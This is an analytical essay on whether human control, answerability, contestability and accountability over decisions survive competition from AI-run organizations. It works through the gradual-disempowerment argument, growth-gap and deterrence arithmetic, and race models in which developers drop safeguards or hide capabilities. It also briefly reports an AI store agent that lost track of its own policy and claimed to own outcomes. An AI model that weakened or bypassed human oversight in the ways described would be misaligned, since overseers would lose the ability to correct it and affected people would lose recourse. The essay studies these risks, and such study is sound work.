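# Which standards of human control survive competition from AI-run organizations

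## The four standards and the ways a standard can be lost

Companies, public agencies and armed forces work under four standards that keep people in charge of what they decide: human control over decisions (a bank officer signs a refusal), answerability for them (a ministry explains why it stopped a benefit), contestability by the people they affect (a court can overturn either decision), and accountability for their outcomes (a firm that does damage pays for it). AI systems now make some of these decisions without a person approving each one. An organization that allows this may work faster and at lower cost than a competitor that does not. Whether the competitor can still keep a standard depends on which standard it is.

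### AI-run and human-directed organizations

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most operating decisions without a person approving each one, whoever owns the organization. In a human-directed organization, people set and approve the consequential decisions, even if AI does much of the work. Most organizations fall between the two. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring companies, divides this range into five steps by the share of recurring decisions that AI recommends or makes. At the lowest step, people make all of these decisions. At the middle step, AI recommends 10 to 30 percent of them and a person must approve. At the highest step, more than 55 percent run automatically and people review only exceptions. Companies at this step get the best score.

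Counting decisions ignores how important each one is, though. A retailer could automate every price change and still be human-directed in the sense that matters if its directors chose which shops to close. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) comes closer to accounting for importance by proposing that AI developers disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or shutting down AI agents.

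Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is near the AI-run end. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the safety startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable store there, with $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access. The agent picked the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and sent requests to "the Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was unclear. People still had some control over the store. In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that the store had dismissed a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written the attendance policy and then lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after the lab told it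 to look up its own rules. People at the lab, which is the workers' legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, belongs toward the other end. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) recounts that its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a 2025 memo to ask whether AI could do a job before opening a position for a person. AI may end up doing much of Shopify's work under that policy, but a person set it and people apply it. Swan AI, a startup, falls in between. Its three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue with more than twenty AI agents and no further hires. Three people could make every large decision at a company of that size, but they could hardly approve every sales message, and they choose which decisions to leave to the agents.

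### Human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an act when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is that person's own. The paper turns these two ideas into necessary conditions on a system, called tracking and tracing.

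Tracking means that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Its behavior must be such that it would have changed to match if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so a good record of results does not establish tracking.

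For an organization, it is hard to say whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the list open, and it can include designers, legislators and policy-makers as well as the operator. In a company, tracking would mean at least that when the board changes its policy or parliament amends the law, every system that makes the relevant decisions changes them accordingly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also use a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on a single act, and distal ones, such as plans, values and institutional norms. In their example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a sound local reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, whom the head is committed to mentoring. An organization that makes hundreds of thousands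 of small decisions is badly exposed to this kind of failure, because no single file shows the pattern. Tracking then requires that someone review the decisions in bulk and be able to correct the system.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure in which a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The ordinary division of labor produces the same split in companies when a technical team knows where the model fails and an executive takes responsibility for it. To meet this standard, an organization must combine the knowledge and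 the responsibility in one post, and keep them together when the holder leaves. Automation makes that harder over time. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) uses the word "uninvention" for the loss of human skill that follows when a company automates a process it does not fully understand.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that control over a weapon always needs an operator who decides on each attack shortly before it happens, and they also deny that having a person "in the loop" is enough. So an AI-run organization can in principle be under human control, and having people direct an organization doesn't guarantee it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that no universally accepted definition exists, but they take a stricter view and want people to make the final decision in high-risk operations.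 The choice of reading considerably affects how much an organization gives up to stay under human control.

The account has two limits. First, control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions. Second, applying the account to a whole organization extends it beyond the case of one machine. Baum and colleagues analyze only cases where a single person supervises AI agents, and leave aside those where the supervisor is an institution.

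### Answerability, contestability and outcome accountability

Human control describes how an organization makes its decisions. The other three standards are duties that it owes to somebody.

| Standard | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | An identified person or body | Reasons for the decision, and replies to questions | People with standing to ask, including those affected and regulators | After the decision, from a record kept during it |
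| Contestability | The organization, or an outside body with power over it | A challenge that can change the decision | The person affected | After the decision, while a change still helps |
| Outcome accountability | The organization | Compensation or a penalty | The person harmed, or the state | After the harm |

On Baum and colleagues' account, a person is answerable for a decision if others may demand reasons for it, which is different from being to blame. The person may justify the decision, or concede that it was wrong and offer an excuse, and blame comes in only if neither works. The person has a duty to answer even if nobody was at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The duty also holds when nobody can reconstruct which factors shaped the AI system's output, though an acknowledgement or an apology may then be the only honest reply. In practice, the answer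 depends on what the organization wrote down at the time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that banks, insurers and ministries keep a short record of who relied on the AI system's output, who had the power to reject it, and how the matter turned out.

Contestability gives people a means of altering a result, which even a full explanation does not provide. Baum and colleagues treat the ability to inspect an AI system's conduct as a precondition for contesting it, and add that people also need recognized standing and the resources to engage. Standing and resources depend on institutions, and better software cannot supply them.

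Outcome accountability depends least on how a decision was made. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability needs only a fairly simple causal link between the party and the event, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory where a person only presses "start." A part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute that wasn't in the blueprint. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold that person fully responsible for the resulting car. A court could hold the factory's owner strictly liable without settling that question. Andon Labs likewise bears any loss at Andon Market because it signed the lease and put up the money, even though Luna's post asserts that the agent itself owns the outcomes.

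### Two lenders

This example uses invented figures to compare the four standards. Two lenders each decide 1,000,000 loan applications a year and each refuse 300,000. At the human-directed lender, people set the lending policy and approve the consequential decisions, while AI does much of the preparation. At the AI-run lender, AI systems decide applications without a person approving each one. Staff time costs both lenders $60 an hour. Since volume, refusals and wages are the same, any difference in what a standard costs the two lenders comes from how they meet it or whether they meet it at all.

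A single refusal can satisfy one standard and fail the rest. Suppose a credit director wants her lender to stop lending in a certain district and writes a rule refusing everyone who lives there. She understands the software, she knows that applicants will hold her responsible, and the refusals follow her rule exactly. The refusals are therefore under human control, but the lender gives no reasons, hears no appeals, and faces no penalty.

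Suppose instead that a lender's model has learned to mark down applicants who photograph their payslips rather than scan them. Nobody intended this, and nobody at the lender was equipped to notice it. A named officer finds out afterwards, tells a refused applicant exactly what happened and takes the regulator's questions. The lender has answered for the refusal, but the refusal still stands and the applicant receives nothing.

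Under a different procedure, the same applicant might upload new documents through an appeals page, have a second model reverse the refusal, and get her loan. She would have contested the decision successfully, but no person could explain either result to her, and the lender would not compensate her for the house she lost while she waited.

Outcome accountability can also exist without the other three standards. A regulator uses a yearly statistical audit to estimate how many refusals were wrongful and fines the lender a fixed sum for each. None of the lender's staff understand the system, which came from a vendor. Refused applicants never hear why and cannot reopen their cases. If the law asked only for "accountability," a lender could claim to comply with any one of the officer's explanation, the appeals page or the fine.

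### Repeal, nominal compliance and displacement

Erosion, the loss of a standard, takes three forms. Repeal is the open form, as when a legislature removes the right to reasons or a lender deletes the policy clause that sends refusals to an officer. Repeal has a date and an author, so opponents know what to oppose and whom to question.

Nominal compliance keeps the form of a standard without its effect. The officer still signs each refusal but no longer reads the file. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* treats this as a real risk for AI developers and recommends that they show how the people who authorize reserved decisions avoid rubber-stamping AI agents' proposals. Baum and colleagues call the equivalent in their scheme "oversight theatre," and concede that their safeguards make it easier to identify but do not prevent it. Each of the other standards has a hollow version too: a letter of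 reasons that would fit any applicant, an appeals desk that never reverses a decision, a fine on a company with no money to pay it. A rule can also remain formally in place while practice moves away from it. In a 2026 survey cited in *Who Can Say No?*, 82 percent of organizations had found unapproved AI agents running. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough at best.

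Displacement is the growth of rivals that never adopted the standard. A little arithmetic separates it from the other two forms. Let *a* be the human-directed lender's share of all applications, *h* the proportion of its decisions that meet some standard, and *r* the same proportion at its AI-run rival. The proportion of all lending decisions that meet the standard is then

*S* = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

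Repeal and nominal compliance at the human-directed lender lower *h*, while displacement lowers *a*. If the human-directed lender always meets the standard (*h* = 1) and its rival never does (*r* = 0), equal volumes give *S* = 0.5. If half of the human-directed lender's applicants then move to the rival, the human-directed lender decides only 500,000 of the 2,000,000 applications and *S* falls to 0.25, although neither lender has changed its policy. Applicants went where loans were cheaper or quicker, and investors may have followed them. None of them needed to have a view about the standard. A regulator who inspected only the human-directed lender would find full compliance every year until that lender closed.

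Whether competition pushes in this direction is a separate question, but the mechanism is plausible. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that falling marginal costs at firms using AI agents would favor concentration, and that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing without bound seem intrinsic to humans. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects the threat to established companies to come from newcomers with almost no people in them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports Petersson's guess that full replacement is zero years away for a vending-machine business, about two for something like Walmart and five for health care. His dates deserve some caution, because his company builds such businesses and Andon Market had yet to make a profit two months after he spoke. The mechanism does not depend on those dates, only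 on a rival that is cheaper or faster and free of the standard. Tightening the rules for the human-directed lender alone would not stop it, and would speed it up if the tighter rules raised that lender's costs.

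## The argument that competition selects against human oversight

Displacement depends on AI-run organizations growing faster than human-directed ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition will drive this displacement throughout society, until people lose control of their own institutions. In their account, companies, governments and consumers each rely on people a little less because they benefit from doing so, and the small steps add up. This doesn't require any AI system to seek power, unlike the many accounts of AI risk that describe a sudden takeover by a power-seeking system.

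### Six premises

The argument comes down to six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. They do so partly because people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought.
2. AI systems will come to do nearly all of that work better or more cheaply than people, including the making of decisions.
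3. Organizations have strong incentives to make the switch, and those that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that do not.
4. A system that needs people less also gives them less influence, so its results drift away from what people want.
5. The economy, the state and culture depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one speeds up the loss in the others.
6. Making each AI system do what its designers intend, which researchers call alignment, would not be enough to stop this, and nobody has a concrete plan that would.

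If all six hold, humanity as a whole could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

The dependence on human labor in premise 1 is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A government that lives on income tax needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn, and a company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. This dependence protects even people who never vote or complain, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. A government seems to have little incentive to represent its citizens when it depends less on their labor, as in rentier states, which live on oil or a similar resource. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits.

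For an organization deciding whether to keep its standards, premise 3 matters most. Kulveit and colleagues support it with four incentives to adopt AI, the most direct of which is competitive pressure. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would put a company with strict human oversight at a serious disadvantage. A lender whose officer takes two days to review an application will lose applicants to one that replies in a minute, as long as the faster decisions are about as good. If they are much worse, the faster lender will accumulate bad loans, and competition will favor the slower one.

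Another incentive is scalability. A good loan officer takes years to train, but anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained model, and the copies work day and night. To double in size, a human-directed lender must find and train enough reviewers to roughly double its staff of them, while its AI-run rival rents more chips. Oversight in this case limits how fast a firm can grow, which is a heavier burden than a higher wage bill.

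Governance gaps arise because AI develops faster than regulators can adapt, so firms can hand decisions to AI before any rule covers them. Anticipatory disinvestment is when people stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace. A bank that expects to automate credit analysis in five years has little reason to train analysts now, and students have little reason to enter the field. This makes replacement more likely, since few competent people remain to compete with the AI. The loss of training particularly damages oversight, because reviewers usually learn to spot bad decisions by doing the same kind of work themselves.

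These are good reasons to expect pressure against oversight, but they do not show how strong that pressure is. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how far an overseen firm would fall behind its competitors each year, and the answer surely differs between an online lender and a hospital.

According to premise 5, legislation, the obvious remedy, would probably not hold. Suppose a parliament requires a person to approve every loan refusal. Lenders that would gain from full automation now have a reason to evade the rule and to spend part of their profits on lobbying and winning over public opinion. If they succeed, their profits rise and they can spend more. The state also has reasons to give way, since it competes with other states, wants cheap administration, and may get a growing part of its revenue from those same lenders. Meanwhile, citizens find it harder to organize in defense of the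 rule because AI systems produce more of what they read and watch and give governments new ways to influence them.

### Selection without intent

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge several predecessors. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the erosion of human values by evolutionary competition among the threats to humanity's future, and he returned to it in 2014. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favor AI systems over humans. Andrew Critch's "production web," which Kulveit and colleagues cite from his 2023 paper with Stuart Russell, is closest to the subject of AI-run organizations. In this scenario, automated companies trade more and more with one another until nobody can say whether their output still serves people.

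In all of these arguments, competition can select against oversight without anyone planning it. Selection requires that organizations differ in how much oversight they keep, that their practices last or spread by imitation, and that those practices are linked to growth. An organization that drops human review gains the same advantage whether its manager was lazy or had calculated the savings.

The comparison with biology is limited because legislatures, courts and customers decide much of what makes a company profitable, while nobody decides which animals survive a drought. If a regulator closes lenders that cannot explain why they refuse loans, selection favors lenders that can. Competition alone therefore does not determine which standards disappear, because that depends on how much a standard disadvantages the companies that keep it and on what others do to offset the disadvantage.

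### How fast a growth gap works

Suppose that human-directed firms hold 90 percent of a market and grow 5 percent a year, while their AI-run rivals hold 10 percent and grow 10 percent. The human-directed firms start out nine times as large as their rivals. Each year's growth multiplies that ratio by 1.05/1.10, or about 0.955. The two groups are equal in size after *t* years, when

9 × (1.05 / 1.10)^*t* = 1

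Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10 / 1.05) = 2.197 / 0.0465 ≈ 47 years

If the rivals grow 50 percent a year instead, the divisor becomes ln(1.50/1.05), or 0.357, and *t* falls to about 6 years. For any starting share *a* above one half, with human-directed firms growing at rate *g* and rivals at a higher rate *k*, the formula is

*t* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) / ln((1 + *k*) / (1 + *g*))

The table shows the share that human-directed firms would still hold at different dates if they started with 90 percent and grew 5 percent a year.

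| Rivals' growth per year | Share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 85 percent | 78 percent | 47 |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 70 percent | 38 percent | 16 |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 20 percent | under 1 percent | 6 |

In the 47-year case, the human-directed firms never shrink, but the share of decisions that meet the standard falls. By the time their rivals match them in size, these firms are ten times as large as when they started, and their managers could reasonably report half a century of success.

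A one-time cost lowers the human-directed firms' share only once. If adopting a standard made these firms a fifth smaller but left their growth equal to their rivals', their share would drop from 90 to about 88 percent and stay there. A lasting growth gap, however small, eventually takes the share toward zero, so it matters a great deal whether a standard slows growth every year. Owners can absorb a yearly expense without slowing the firm if they accept lower dividends, but a firm that would have reinvested the money grows more slowly.

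The calculation holds the gap constant for decades, but in any real market it would change. Many human-directed firms would abandon the standard to copy their rivals before they dwindled, so it would probably disappear sooner than in the table. The calculation also leaves out strategy, which formal race models cover.

### When a standard survives

The size of the gap depends on what the standard costs a firm, what it brings in, and what happens to firms that drop it. Let *c* be the yearly private cost of keeping the standard and *b* its yearly private benefit, such as fewer bad loans or customers who stay because they trust the lender. Let *q* be the probability that someone detects and punishes a firm for dropping the standard, and *F* the size of the sanction. If the firm's profit before any of this is *P*, then it earns *P* − *c* + *b* by keeping the standard and can expect *P* − *qF*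 by dropping it. Keeping it is at least as profitable when

*P* − *c* + *b* ≥ *P* − *qF*

which simplifies to the survival condition:

*c* ≤ *b* + *qF*

This condition is simple accounting that follows deterrence economics, which assumes that an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the probability and size of the penalty. It is not an established result about how firms behave, since managers may keep a standard out of conviction or drop one that was making them money. Competition can still enforce the condition among firms that never make this calculation, because those that violate it have less to reinvest.

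A hypothetical lender shows how the condition relates to the growth figures. It has $100 million in capital, earns 10 percent a year, and reinvests everything. A standard costs it $7 million a year but saves it $2 million in bad loans, a net cost of $5 million. The lender therefore grows 5 percent a year, while a rival of the same size without the standard grows 10 percent. If costs and savings rise in line with capital, this is the 47-year case. An expected penalty of $5 million a year on the rival would close the gap. If the regulator catches one offender in ten each year, the fine has to be $50 million, half the rival's capital. If it catches one in fifty, the fine has to be $250 million, which the rival could not pay.

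The 6-year case can't happen this way. A lender that earns 10 percent on its capital can't grow 50 percent a year out of its own profits, however much oversight it abandons. It would need far higher returns or a lot of outside money, which investors would supply only if they believed the business could expand without hiring. Fast displacement therefore depends much more on how well AI systems scale than on how much human review costs. Fines would also be almost useless against it, because offsetting a gap of 45 percentage points on $100 million of capital would take an expected penalty of $45 million a year. Losing the right to operate might still deter such a firm.

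All four terms can change while the standard stays the same. When firms stop training people, competent reviewers become scarce and *c* rises. When regulators lag behind the technology, *q* falls, and successful lobbying reduces *F*. If customers come to see a decision by a person as slow and old-fashioned, *b* falls too. A standard might easily satisfy the condition this year and fail it in ten years. This is how a single company would experience the feedback between economy, state and culture.

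The balance of costs and benefits can also shift in a standard's favor, for instance if insurers begin to charge more for unreviewed decisions. But harm to outsiders affects whether a standard survives only if someone makes the firm pay for it. A standard that costs a lender $5 million and spares refused applicants $50 million in losses still won't survive competition if the lender gains nothing from it and faces no penalty for dropping it.

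### Owners with aligned advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, objects that if alignment succeeds and AI systems reliably serve the people they work for, owners and politicians will have advisers that tell them truthfully where each step is leading. People who value their own power would hardly choose a path on which they lost it. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely, against the advice of honest and extremely capable assistants, that all of them lost control. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can retaliate if another breaks an agreement. The critique's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe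 from misaligned AI.

The economic part of the objection is that even if people no longer earn wages, some of them will own capital, and the income from AI labor will go to them unless AI systems acquire property of their own. Competition gives owners no obvious reason to let that happen. An owner can tell her AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and still collect the profit. An aligned system could copy any strategy that a rival's system used and defer to its owner only on what to do with the proceeds. On this view, competition does not select against ultimate human control, because keeping it costs almost nothing.

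Defenders of the argument can answer that alignment will probably never be perfect or free. Even a well-aligned system takes time and money to verify, and a competitor that skips the verification ships its product sooner. Companies also face this choice again with every new version. An honest adviser might report that the next model would save the company and had a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner close to bankruptcy could well accept those odds. Even if the advice were honest every time, the chance that all seven models in a series of such upgrades were aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48 percent, assuming the risks were independent.

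In a thought experiment that extends the reply, two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A instructs its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Team A's AI can choose any plan that team B's can, as well as plans that don't keep its people in charge, so team B can at best match team A's power.

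The logic is sound, but it shows only that team B cannot do better than team A. If staying in charge slowed team B's growth to 9.9 percent a year, against team A's 10, and team B started out nine times as large, it would stay ahead for about 2,400 years. The thought experiment is persuasive because under its rules the weaker team dies after a week, however small the difference. Some rivalries, especially wars, may resemble that, but most markets have room for firms of unequal strength.

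It is harder to judge whether AI advisers would help people coordinate. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argues that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned. Each AI can recognize the race and still advise its user to keep competing, because a user who stops alone loses. Better advisers might negotiate a truce, but they might also find cleverer ways to cheat on it, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Advice also helps only if people want it. Many economists could have warned Hugo Chávez about price controls in Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway.

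The objection targets premise 6, that alignment would not be enough, and the conclusion that humanity as a whole loses power. It largely succeeds against the conclusion, provided that alignment is cheap and lasting. Kulveit and colleagues do not show in detail how the last few owners and heads of government would lose their position. The objection is weaker if alignment is only partial, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches how things might then go wrong. In this scenario, some twenty AI developers and several rival blocs of states compete, and less faithful systems give their users an advantage. People who refuse such systems control a shrinking share of wealth, while the rest adopt beliefs that excuse using them. The critique describes this scenario as more convincing than expected.

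The objection leaves premise 3, that firms with strict oversight fall behind, intact. It even relies on that premise, since the owner in the example keeps her wealth by letting her systems run unchecked. Shareholders today similarly collect dividends from companies whose daily decisions they know nothing about. An owner with a loyal AI lender may keep some human control, because the lender's decisions follow her wishes. But tracking, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires a response to all the morally relevant reasons, including a refused applicant's. Answerability, contestability and outcome accountability are duties to outsiders, and an owner who cares only about her own power has no motive to keep them. According to the critique itself, market forces will disempower most people while those who own capital and run the AI companies stay in charge, which gives no reason to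 think that a borrower will still be able to appeal.

The critique also suggests waiting until the problem appears before addressing it, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI systems to help them respond. That is reasonable if displacement takes 47 years, but if it takes 6, a legislature that notices the trend in the third year and passes a law in the sixth will regulate a market in which AI-run firms already do half the business.

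### The pace of organizational change

Whether the slow or the fast case is more realistic depends on how quickly organizations can put AI to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the effect on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles.

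This objection concerns *k* in the growth formula. If AI-run firms must wait for trials, licenses, customers and courts, they will grow at closer to 10 percent a year than 50. That weakens premise 3 on timing but does not change the direction of the effect, because a small lasting gap leads to the same outcome as a large one, only decades later.

The effect of a bottleneck also depends on which firms it slows. Clinical trials delay every drug company, whether people or AI systems run it, but an established bank's habits, job descriptions and internal politics delay only that bank. A newcomer that AI systems have run from its first day has no old departments to reorganize, so incumbents' slowness to change can hasten their displacement. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strong where the obstacle lies outside the firm and applies to everyone.

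They also do not want all of these obstacles to remain. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The same reasoning would suggest removing a requirement for human approval that adds delay and catches no errors. Organizations would keep such a requirement only if they were penalized for dropping it, and few people would defend that penalty for long.

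The evidence from Kapoor and colleagues also bears on premise 2, that AI will outperform people at nearly everything. They see a growing gap between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily checked results and their performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap lasts, competition will put the most pressure on human oversight of decisions with quick, measurable results, such as setting a price or routing a delivery. A firm that handed its long-term strategy to AI would gain less and might lose a good deal. But these findings describe the systems of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The findings therefore suggest that the pressure on oversight of open-ended decisions will be delayed, more than that these decisions are permanently exempt.

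In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and question whether oversight is a handicap at all. They predict that the economic effects of AI will take decades, that people and organizations will keep control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's work. They point to self-driving cars, where the less careful companies did not win. Cruise lost its license, which they think is a large part of why it fell behind Waymo, and safety problems also contributed to Uber's failure in the same business.

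If they are right about the cause, a safeguard satisfied the survival condition under real competition, and premise 3 is false as a general law. But the conditions were favorable. A car crash is public and easy to attribute, which makes *q* high, and a regulator that can take away a company's license controls an *F* large enough to end the business. *q* is lower when a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, because the public doesn't see the refusal and the applicant may never learn that it was wrong.

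## What organizations do when a rival drops a safeguard

Managers usually watch their competitors closely, though a company can lose ground to AI-run rivals for years without reacting. When one competitor drops a safeguard, the others must decide whether to follow. Some companies drop it first because they expect a rival to do so. Economists study these decisions with race models, in which developers of a risky technology can trade safety for speed.

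### A race with a single choice

An early example for AI is the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each developer in the model makes its safety decision once, and the wish to finish first can lead it to sacrifice safety. A simplified race with invented figures shows how. Two developers compete for a prize of $100 million, and each either keeps a safeguard or drops it to move faster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one drops the safeguard, it wins 80 percent of the time. A winner without the safeguard has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The table shows a developer's expected gain in millions of dollars.

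| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the safeguard | 50 | 20 |
| Developer drops it | 64 | 40 |

Each organization earns more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each expects $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have had if both had kept it.

A greater danger changes the result. Let *p* be the chance of disaster. If the rival keeps the safeguard, dropping it brings 80 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 50 from keeping it only if *p* is below 37.5 percent. If the rival has dropped it, dropping it too brings 50 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 20 from keeping it if *p* is below 60 percent. Between those two values, each developer does best by copying the other, so the safeguard survives if each expects the other to keep it. Above 60 percent, both keep it because each does better that way whatever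 the other does.

### When two firms pause together

In a real race, firms can change course and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety research has made safe, and it would end all profits for both firms. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*.

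If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe speed, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm slows to the safe speed while its rival races on, it gives up a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress still hurts it. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with these two amounts.

Suppose that *α* is 40 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent and *g* is one half. These numbers are invented, and the risk is assumed to stay constant once the firms are ahead of safety research. The two thresholds are then

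(1 − 0.5) × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.10 and (1 − 0.5) × 0.40 = 0.20

If the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year, the firms race, and no agreement to slow down can last. Above 20 percent, joint restraint is stable and permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced. Between 10 and 20 percent, both outcomes are stable. For example, with a risk of 15 percent and future profits discounted at 30 percent a year, staying at the safe speed is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth four times. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In their own numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader who slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than by racing, which is enough to keep the race going.

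The firms stop completely only in some situations. If they are equally advanced and somewhat ahead of safety research, they pause until it catches up and then continue at its speed. If one of them leads, it eventually waits for the other. If safety research is too far behind, they race on because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued risk. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient owners make restraint easier to sustain.

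In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and other industry leaders, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported the call. Such statements could matter in the middle range, where each firm will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Below that range they would have no effect, because a firm would gain by racing even if it believed its rival would slow down.

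### Hidden capabilities

AI developers usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can spend the whole lag building a lead before the other firm notices and starts racing too. Retaliation then comes too late for the threat of it to deter the first firm.

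With the same invented figures, the lag matters only when the risk is between 10 and 20 percent. Joint restraint fails at any lag if the risk is lower, and can survive any lag if it is higher. At 11 percent, restraint holds only if the lag is no more than about six months. At 15 percent, it holds with a lag of up to about three years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. They assume, however, that a model creates no risk until its release. If unreleased models are already dangerous inside the company, secrecy does more harm than their calculation shows.

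### Whether a larger danger restrains anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about large dangers. In its model, the first firm to deploy takes nearly everything, and each firm assumes that its rival is already pushing toward deployment. A firm that waits suffers the same disaster if the rival's system fails, so the danger doesn't affect its decision to deploy. A worse disaster therefore deters no firm, and it widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss.

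The two models differ mainly on whether waiting changes what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the rival also wants to stay in business and has time to respond. Several developers sell competing models today, so a race with a single winner describes the present market poorly. It might describe a later stage better, if one developer's lead began to speed up that developer's research.

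Even where rivals do respond, one firm's restraint may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed, to have little effect on it. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between one firm's restraint and a common rule is more informative than the figures.

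### Firms that see the loss coming

Competition can also push firms into a loss that all of them foresee. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes one such loss, a fall in demand. When AI replaces workers, they have less to spend, and every firm in the sector loses revenue. A firm that automates keeps all of the wages it saves but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

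Let *s* be the saving per automated task, *d* the demand the sector loses per automated task, *N* the number of firms, and *m* a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm maximizes its own profit by automating a share (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*m* of its tasks. The share that would maximize the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *d*)/*m*.

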